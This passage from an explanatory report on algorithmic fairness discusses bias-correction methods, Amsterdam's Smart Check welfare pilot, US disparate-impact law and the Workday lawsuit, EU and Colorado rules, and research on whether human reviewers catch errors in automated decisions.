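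Small groups lose most because the overall rate is close to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's rate has further to move. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a population in which 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority had the outcome, with the minority making up a fifth of the population. After reweighing, the share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. When the majority had the higher rate, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the simulations, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

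One type of model, a decision tree, started with a gap of only 0.3 points, and reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

The simulated records were accurate, but real ones may not be. Doctors in the United States screen women from ethnic minorities less often for depression after childbirth, so the records may understate how many have it. Reweighing would then raise these women's predicted risk and could correct part of the error. The formula is the same whether or not the records are accurate, so a developer needs other evidence to find out if they are.

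### Constrained training and separate thresholds

A developer can also build fairness into the objective. Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose gap between groups stays below a limit, or adds a penalty for the gap:

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

Suppose one model is wrong about 15% of people and has a gap of 10 percentage points, while another is wrong about 16% and has a gap of 4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 16 and 16.4, so training favours the first model. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 20 and 18, so it favours the second. Somebody has to choose $\lambda$, and so decide how many extra errors a smaller gap is worth. A 2018 version trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first whenever the second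 is right.

Companies that buy software often cannot retrain it. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a correction that leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold.

Among applicants with correct claims, the invented welfare office with 100 applicants flagged 20% of the women and 10% of the men. Suppose it raises the threshold for women from 0.6 to 0.65, which spares four women with correct claims and one with a wrong claim from investigation. The false positive rate is now 10% for both sexes, but the office finds 50% of the women's wrong claims and 60% of the men's. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same for women and men. If the model cannot predict any better for women, the office has to predict worse for men. It could ignore the scores of a randomly chosen fifth of the men and investigate a random 10% of that group. On average it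 would still investigate 10% of men with correct claims, but find only 50% of the men's wrong claims.

The rates now match, but the office must know everyone's sex when it decides, and it treats a woman and a man who both score 0.62 differently because of their sex. Some decisions also depend on chance. Narla found this when two identical runs of Fairlearn's threshold software gave different results, because the software uses random numbers to settle some cases.

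In September 2026 Narla reported how separate thresholds performed in eight evaluations, in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The software tried to equalise selection rates. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and model where the gap began above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four combinations where the gap began below 5 points. With one model for loans to farm businesses, for example, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

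Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so a single decision could move that group's rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. The last failure disappeared when the software set its thresholds using records that were not in the model's training data. The evidence that the method harms models that are already nearly fair is weaker, because all four combinations came from two lending datasets.

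A model can also get worse while the gap between groups narrows. One model for consumer loans had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Some of this increase in predicted defaults came from a simultaneous change in how the software balanced the two kinds of error, and the study could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the correction.

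### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer may not need to correct a model if an equally accurate one already treats groups more equally. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that equally accurate models can also give conflicting predictions about the same person. Two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants may disagree about up to 200 of them. For those people, the result can depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the computer read the training records.

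American law can hold a company liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative that meets its business needs, so some scholars and regulators want companies to train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Sceptics object that the search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* answers with a stopping rule. Let $c$ be the cost of training another model and $b$ the value that the company puts on reducing the gap by one percentage point. The company may stop once

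$$b \times \text{expected reduction from one more model} \le c$$

If training a model costs £50 and narrowing the gap by one point is worth £1,000, the company can stop when the expected reduction from the next model is less than 0.05 points. It cannot know the expected reduction exactly, but it can calculate an upper limit from the models it has already trained and show the calculation to a court.

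In tests on lending, income and mortgage data, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the expected gain from each new one was only hundredths of a point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense was not a good reason to skip the search in these tests. Real lenders use much larger datasets, which make training more expensive and probably leave less variation between models. The model with the smallest gap in a test may also owe part of its result to luck and do worse on new applicants.

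Outsiders have a harder time than the company finding a less discriminatory method. In a case about how the insurer State Farm processes claims, the plaintiffs ask whether an equally valid method with less discriminatory impact is available. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), investigators lack efficient ways to find such alternatives. Retraining alone also keeps a model's original target, so it could not have achieved what changing the target from cost to illness did for American hospitals.

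### Making some people worse off

When the welfare office decided some men's cases at random, it found fewer of their wrong claims and did not help any women. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that standard fairness methods routinely level down.

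Their main example is a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 patients of each race will develop cancer, and the program identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the program identifies 70 of them. It accepts the extra false alarms this causes, but judges that lowering the threshold further would cause too many. It could close the remaining gap by relabelling ten of the identified white patients as low risk, but those ten would then miss early treatment and no Black patient would benefit.

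This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers usually ask for the most accurate model that makes the groups equal, without specifying the level. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the prediction is least certain, and both groups include people with uncertain predictions. The most accurate solution therefore raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples supplied with Fairlearn, which uses constrained training, and AI Fairness 360, which uses reweighing. Both reached near-equality partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. The usual reports show only the gap between groups, so a user would not see this loss. In image recognition, other researchers found that most fairness methods reduced the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

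Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that help nobody. Their objection doesn't apply to a college with 60 places, where group A loses a place so that group B can gain one. A lower rate can also be a benefit, as when a welfare office wrongly investigates fewer people.

Some egalitarians accept levelling down because they value equality for its own sake. Another possible defence is that a hospital will face more pressure to replace a program that serves everyone equally badly. But creating that pressure would harm patients whose cancer goes undetected, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers do not collect the evidence that would justify this harm.

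The more practical replies give up strict equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum for every group, such as identifying at least 75% of future cancers. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses this idea along with maximin, the principle of choosing the model under which the worst-off group does best. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. In the cancer example, maximin alone would rank a model that identifies 80 white patients and 70 patients in the other group equal to one that identifies 70 in each. A baseline of 80 for white patients would rule out the second model.

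A minimum has its own drawback, because finding more cancers usually means more false alarms. A hospital with a fixed number of scans might have to take some of them from the other group, and would then have to choose between the groups again.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers checked welfare applications for irregularities and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped a model would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors. With the childcare scandal in mind, they also wanted to show that a city could do better.

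The city had a reasonable case for the model. People who receive too much assistance have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city would test whether the model worked and had not decided in advance to keep it.

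The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

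The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the Council called for the city to stop. The Council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. The city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam, a website that describes the city's projects, lists the Council's "valuable input" as an example of citizen participation without mentioning that the Council had called for the city to stop. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023.

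The city also had to decide what fairness meant. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
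| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against Dutch applicants on the last measure and against non-Dutch applicants on the others. The city chose the second measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too focused on efficiency.

The chosen measure was easy to explain but less strict than it sounds. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these records and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants had something to investigate. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

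In May 2022 the team ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked its choices without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than those with it, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

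To correct the model, the team reweighted the training records by nationality, so that errors by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and errors by people with Western nationalities counted for more. This removed almost all of the gap between those two groups. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, a gap nobody had tried to correct. The gap between parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for it. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

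### The pilot

The city then used the model to screen live applications in a pilot. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official description of the system, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Staff still made the decisions. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third decided the claim.

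The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so both biases had reversed.

De Koning and others wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

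### Explanations for the failure

The excess of investigations and the reversed biases probably had different causes.

The training data can explain the excess. More than half of the 3,400 past cases had deserved investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. Among all applicants, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. If half of the training cases deserved investigation and 7% of real applications do, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a true chance of only about 9%:

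$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096, \qquad \frac{0.096}{1.096} \approx 9\%$$

The calculation assumes that applicants otherwise resemble the training cases, and it relies on the share that caseworkers flag, which is only a rough guide to the share that deserves investigation. But the calculation shows how easily a threshold of 0.56 could flag far too many people. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

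The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighed model had shown almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants before the pilot, so overcorrection for nationality, which reweighing had caused with the decision tree in the simulations, does not by itself explain the result. The weights also did not target sex. Something other than the weights must therefore have differed between the earlier tests and the pilot.

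The 22% difference may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 72 of the men (9%) and 88 of the women (11%). The rate for women would be 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly one time in five. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 27% of the men and 33% of the women, the ratio would be the same but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% without a margin of error, so the figure alone does not establish that the model was biased against women.

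The applicants may also have changed since 2021 and 2022, when the test applications came in, or the staff may have judged them differently. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective interpretation, and in the pilot, unlike the earlier test, investigations had consequences. This cannot be settled from the disclosed data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received totals for each group. These totals do not show how applicants' circumstances changed, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

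The model failed by the fairness measure the city had chosen, so the choice of measure does not explain the failure. Another measure might have led the city to correct the model differently, but none would have satisfied everyone. As the impossibility theorems predict when base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. The city's choice of which groups to compare mattered more. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to migrant women, for example, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

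De Zwart also thought the purpose was wrong, and that no technical change could make it legitimate to judge people by what others had done. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which the City of Amsterdam published in the month of the first test, had described structural bias as "a social issue first and a technical issue second". De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

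The pilot provides little evidence about this objection, because it would also apply to a model that worked. The Council's figure of 3% does support its complaint about proportion. If 48 of 1,600 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest will flag about 116 people, 78 of whom committed no fraud. Officials could answer that they were also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common and can leave people in debt, and that caseworkers were already searching for both with poor results.

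After the cancellation, those caseworkers took over again. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision, since the city's analysis had found their work biased. The city promised a report on the bias in the caseworkers' decisions but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the Council had always called the old process discriminatory.

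## Law, appeal and the decision not to automate

Amsterdam's officials stopped their welfare model themselves. When an organisation keeps using a system that disadvantages a group, the people it turns down have to rely on the law. In the United States, workers and job applicants can sue over indirect discrimination, though in 2026 the federal government set out to make such claims much harder to win.

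### From *Griggs* to a screening program

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used to keep its Black workers in the lowest-paid department. It began requiring aptitude tests for its better jobs on the day in July 1965 when Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect. It also required a high-school diploma, which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in the state had. White employees hired before these rules were doing the same jobs well without diplomas.

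The lower courts found that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Later rulings and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 developed the decision into a test with three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
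2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses an alternative that would serve its needs equally well with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a company's screening program marks down applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, it forwards 600 men and 400 women to a recruiter. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, well below four-fifths. Without the penalty for gaps, the program would forward 580 men and 540 women, so the penalty accounts for most of the disparity. A learned model may have no separate penalty to switch off. The 1991 Act lets applicants challenge a decision process as a whole if they show that its parts cannot be separated.

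The company then has to justify the penalty. It might show that 20% of past recruits with gaps left within a year, compared with 12% of the others. The applicants might reply that a short questionnaire about the job's hours and duties predicts early departures just as well, and would forward 570 men and 550 women. If the company still refuses to switch, it loses, unless the questionnaire serves its needs less well in some other way, such as by costing an extra $20,000 at $10 an applicant.

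### The dispute over the federal guidelines

An executive order had already directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact doctrine was constitutional as her agency applied it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, answered on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects regardless of what the employer probably intended.

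The office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes. It argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, employers are always at risk of a lawsuit, and their easiest protection is to adjust the results by race. It adds that the government may not push companies into discrimination that the government could not practise itself. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII.

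The Office of Legal Counsel would keep the doctrine, but only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The difference matters for the invented company:

| Question | 1978 guidelines | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the disparity? | Once the overall gap is large enough, the company should examine each part of its process | The applicants must identify the penalty and prove that it caused the gap |
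| Is the penalty justified? | The company needs a formal study linking gaps to performance in the job | The penalty only has to be a rational way to serve a valid purpose |
| Is there an alternative? | The company should have looked for one as part of its study | The applicants must prove that one is equally effective, including on cost |

Under the opinion, the company would almost certainly win. Its figures on early departures show a rational purpose, and the extra $20,000 rules out the alternative. The office also objects on practical grounds that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items for documenting just one kind of study. Few small employers could manage that without a consultant.

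The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have written a reply, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They deny that the doctrine demands racial proportionality and object that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that Congress wrote the standard into the statute and that such opinions bind only the executive branch.

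Kim and Johnson make the stronger argument about the statute. The Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win in 1989, and Congress passed the 1991 Act in response, as the Daily Journal recounts. One stated purpose of the Act was to restore the meaning that "business necessity" had before 1989. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the Act as changing only who has to prove the justification, but it would accept a practice that is merely "rational, convenient, or helpful". That standard is weaker than even the 1989 ruling's, which required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way.

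The constitutional argument against disparate-impact liability is harder to dismiss. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld this liability but warned that it could lead to quotas unless courts limited it. The two sides disagree most about an employer that drops a requirement for everyone because it excludes too many Black applicants. Defenders of the doctrine say this is not discrimination because the new rule is the same for everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, a developer who trains 60 equally accurate models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap might also be discriminating. But the office would also hold an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller gap, so employers have to consider the gap to avoid liability.

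The attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states took the opposite position in their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability constitutional and still enforceable, and point out that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. They agree that the doctrine exposes hidden intent, but also value it for removing unnecessary barriers that nobody intended.

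Both sides appeal to equality. In the Justice Department's announcement, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would restore "equal opportunities in the American workplace". The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states want "equal opportunity for everyone". They disagree about whether a woman who spent a year caring for a baby has an equal opportunity when a company penalizes career gaps. The federal side would say she does if the company applies the penalty to men with gaps too. The states would ask whether the company needs the penalty at all.

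The agencies that share the 1978 guidelines have been abandoning them one at a time. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its hiring rules. The Labor Department dropped its version on 26 October 2026, when the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and to end the related record-keeping duties through a separate proposal, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

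Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII, so applicants and states could still sue. It could also hurt employers, because the guidelines gave them an accepted way to prove that a test was job-related, according to the National Law Review. The bigger change for applicants is the EEOC's decision to stop disparate-impact investigations, which Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may have biases built in. An applicant who suspects such a tool of bias must now find her own evidence or persuade a state to look for it.

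### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday was not the employer, but federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a supplier can be an agent if employers use its software for a task their own staff used to do, such as rejecting or recommending candidates. A supplier of spreadsheets would not qualify, because a spreadsheet only applies the criteria that a recruiter enters. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the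 age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over across the country.

There are good practical reasons to hold suppliers liable. If 100 companies use the same faulty tool, it may reject the same person 100 times, while each company sees only one rejection. The supplier is also the only party that can repair the tool for everyone. But employers choose their own requirements and settings, and a supplier may not control how strictly they apply them.

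On 22 June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

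Workday denies the allegations. It told reporters that its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, this would be a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination but a poor one to a claim about proxies, since a program that never receives information about disability can still give people lower scores for the months they spent in hospital.

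Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. When a judge decides whether to dismiss a lawsuit, she assumes that the allegations are true. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's tools, rather than recruiters or the employers' own settings, rejected them, and that the tools reject protected groups more often. Workday can then try to justify the criteria the tools used. The Justice Department's June opinion does not bind Lin, and it expressly does not address age discrimination, the claim that has advanced furthest.

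### Duties before anyone complains

Lawsuits come only after harm has occurred, but the European Union's AI Act places duties in advance on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems, including most systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Suppliers must assess risks, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies and some private companies must assess the effect on people's rights before they use a high-risk system. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

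These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment that widened permission to process sensitive data also postponed them to December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not prepare properly until the technical standards were finished. Critics answered that applicants and claimants would go without the protections for another 16 months. The Act also leaves much to the companies it regulates, because it sets no fairness criterion or maximum gap between groups, and most suppliers of hiring and welfare systems check their own compliance.

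A 2024 Colorado law addressed discrimination more directly. Companies that made or used AI for important decisions would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Companies using the systems would also have had to assess them every year. Supporters thought the firms choosing the data and settings should look for bias, since a rejected applicant cannot. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations. He worried about the cost to technology companies and noted that the law regulated results regardless of intent, an objection close to the one the Justice Department later made to the federal guidelines. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump claimed that the law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid different effects on different groups.

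The legislature postponed the law, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on notice, explanation and human review. The new law is easier for businesses to follow, because a company can tell whether it has sent a notice but not whether a court will consider its care "reasonable". Critics reply that a company can do everything the new law requires and still use a program that disadvantages a group.

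The 2024 law would have required the hypothetical company to examine its penalty for career gaps. Under the law that replaced it, a woman the company rejects can learn that a program was involved, find out why it gave her a lower score, and ask a person to reconsider. She may get her interview, but the penalty stays in place for the next applicant. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the penalty, but someone would have to discover the pattern and sue.

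### What explanation and appeal can correct

Explanations of automated decisions are most useful for challenging individual mistakes. Houston's schools rated teachers with a formula based on pupils' test scores, which the company that owned it kept secret, so teachers could not check the calculation. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong. The school district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

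An explanation can also reveal a proxy to the person it harms. If the company tells a woman that it would have interviewed her if not for a gap in her work history in 2023, she will know that the gap was maternity leave, even if the program has no record of the reason. She still cannot tell whether the program treats mothers worse in general, because she would need to see other people's results.

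European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where the law permits such decisions, it usually lets people contest them and have a human step in. A lender might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever a credit agency's score implies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

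A right of appeal helps only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Many never saw the accusation because the state had posted it to online accounts they no longer used. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong.

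Appeals can also create a gap between groups. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 500 native speakers and 500 recent migrants, and four in five appeals succeed. If 20% of native speakers appeal but only 5% of migrants do, the appeals correct 80 mistakes for native speakers and 20 for migrants. An office can reduce this gap by checking a random sample of rejections itself. If it finds that one rule caused many mistakes, it should reopen every case the rule affected, whether or not the person appealed.

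### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Colorado's new law and the EU's both rely on people to notice when a system goes wrong. Ben Green, the critic of narrow fairness tests, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe and let its developers blame somebody else.

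An experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2025) supports him. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them as much as 90% of the time. Doctors at the American hospitals that predicted patients' costs likewise corrected little of the software's bias.

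Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. The county's software gives each report of possible abuse a risk score, and for a time a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, whereas Wilson's participants had little besides a CV and the recommendation. This may explain the difference, though the two studies also differed in the people, the task and the stakes.

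A reviewer needs information that the system lacks, the authority to overrule it, and enough time. A reviewer who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

Overruling a system does not always correct an error. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their high scores suggested. They did so because they thought young people less to blame, which the scores did not take into account. A developer who counted these decisions as errors would be assuming that a sentence should depend only on risk. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges overruled recommendations for leniency more often when a moderate-risk defendant was Black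 than when a similar defendant was white, which added to the racial gap.

### Giving those affected a say they can enforce

Appeal and review both begin after an organisation has chosen its system. People can object earlier, as Amsterdam's Participation Council and the British liver patients did, but neither group could block the system it objected to. German law gives employees more power. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before it adopts guidelines for selecting people for jobs and promotions. Since 2021 the law has stated that this applies when AI helps to draw up the guidelines. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides.

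A works council could refuse the penalty for career gaps, or accept it only if parental leave does not count as a gap. However, current employees elect the council and rejected applicants have no vote, which limits its protection against biased hiring. Existing staff may also prefer rules that favour people like themselves. Even if one affected group consents to a system, its effects on the others still need to be checked.

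### The SyRI judgment

All these remedies leave the system running, but Dutch campaigners wanted a court to stop one such system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). The government used it to detect welfare, tax and labour fraud. The legislation let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including people's jobs, property, debts and benefits, and apply a risk model to them. The system put the people it flagged in a register for up to two years without notifying them. The authorities had used it only in what they called problem districts.

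In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators it used, so nobody could check them. The court found that the safeguards were too weak to justify such a large intrusion. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI ruling was narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as a ruling against discrimination or against welfare algorithms in general. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. They saw a danger that SyRI would link fraud with poverty or a migrant background, but without access to the model they could not tell whether it had. They also left open whether a SyRI flag counted as an automated decision under data protection law. Rotterdam kept scoring its welfare recipients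 until 2021, and Amsterdam went on developing Smart Check.

A government can therefore respond to the judgment by abandoning such systems or by disclosing more about them. Amsterdam disclosed a great deal about its model, which still performed badly.

### When not to automate

Some critics argue that certain decisions should not be left to a model, even one that everyone can inspect. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine programs that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They identify recurring faults, including targets that do not match the real goal, weak predictions and decisions that people cannot effectively contest. Because these faults are so common, they want an organisation to show that its system avoids them before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

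The usual reply is that people are biased too. The program at St George's reproduced its selectors' prejudices, and Amsterdam's caseworkers showed a bias of their own. A 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues strengthens this reply. In their simulation, an algorithm that chose whom to release could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without any increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities. Anyone who rejects such a tool has to accept responsibility for the extra people judges detain.

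But the 42% figure applies only if the algorithm replaces the judges' decisions. In Virginia, where judges kept their discretion, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending. A fair comparison therefore sets the existing process against the new one as staff would use it in practice. A government can make that comparison only if it measures both, as Amsterdam did.

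The reply also leaves out options other than a model or unaided human judgement. A welfare office could check claims at random, which spreads the burden evenly but finds fewer errors than a good model would. It could also simplify the form that people keep getting wrong. German administrative law allows a computer to issue an official decision on its own only if legislation permits it and an official would have had no discretion. Working out a fixed allowance from someone's age might qualify, but judging whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment would not.

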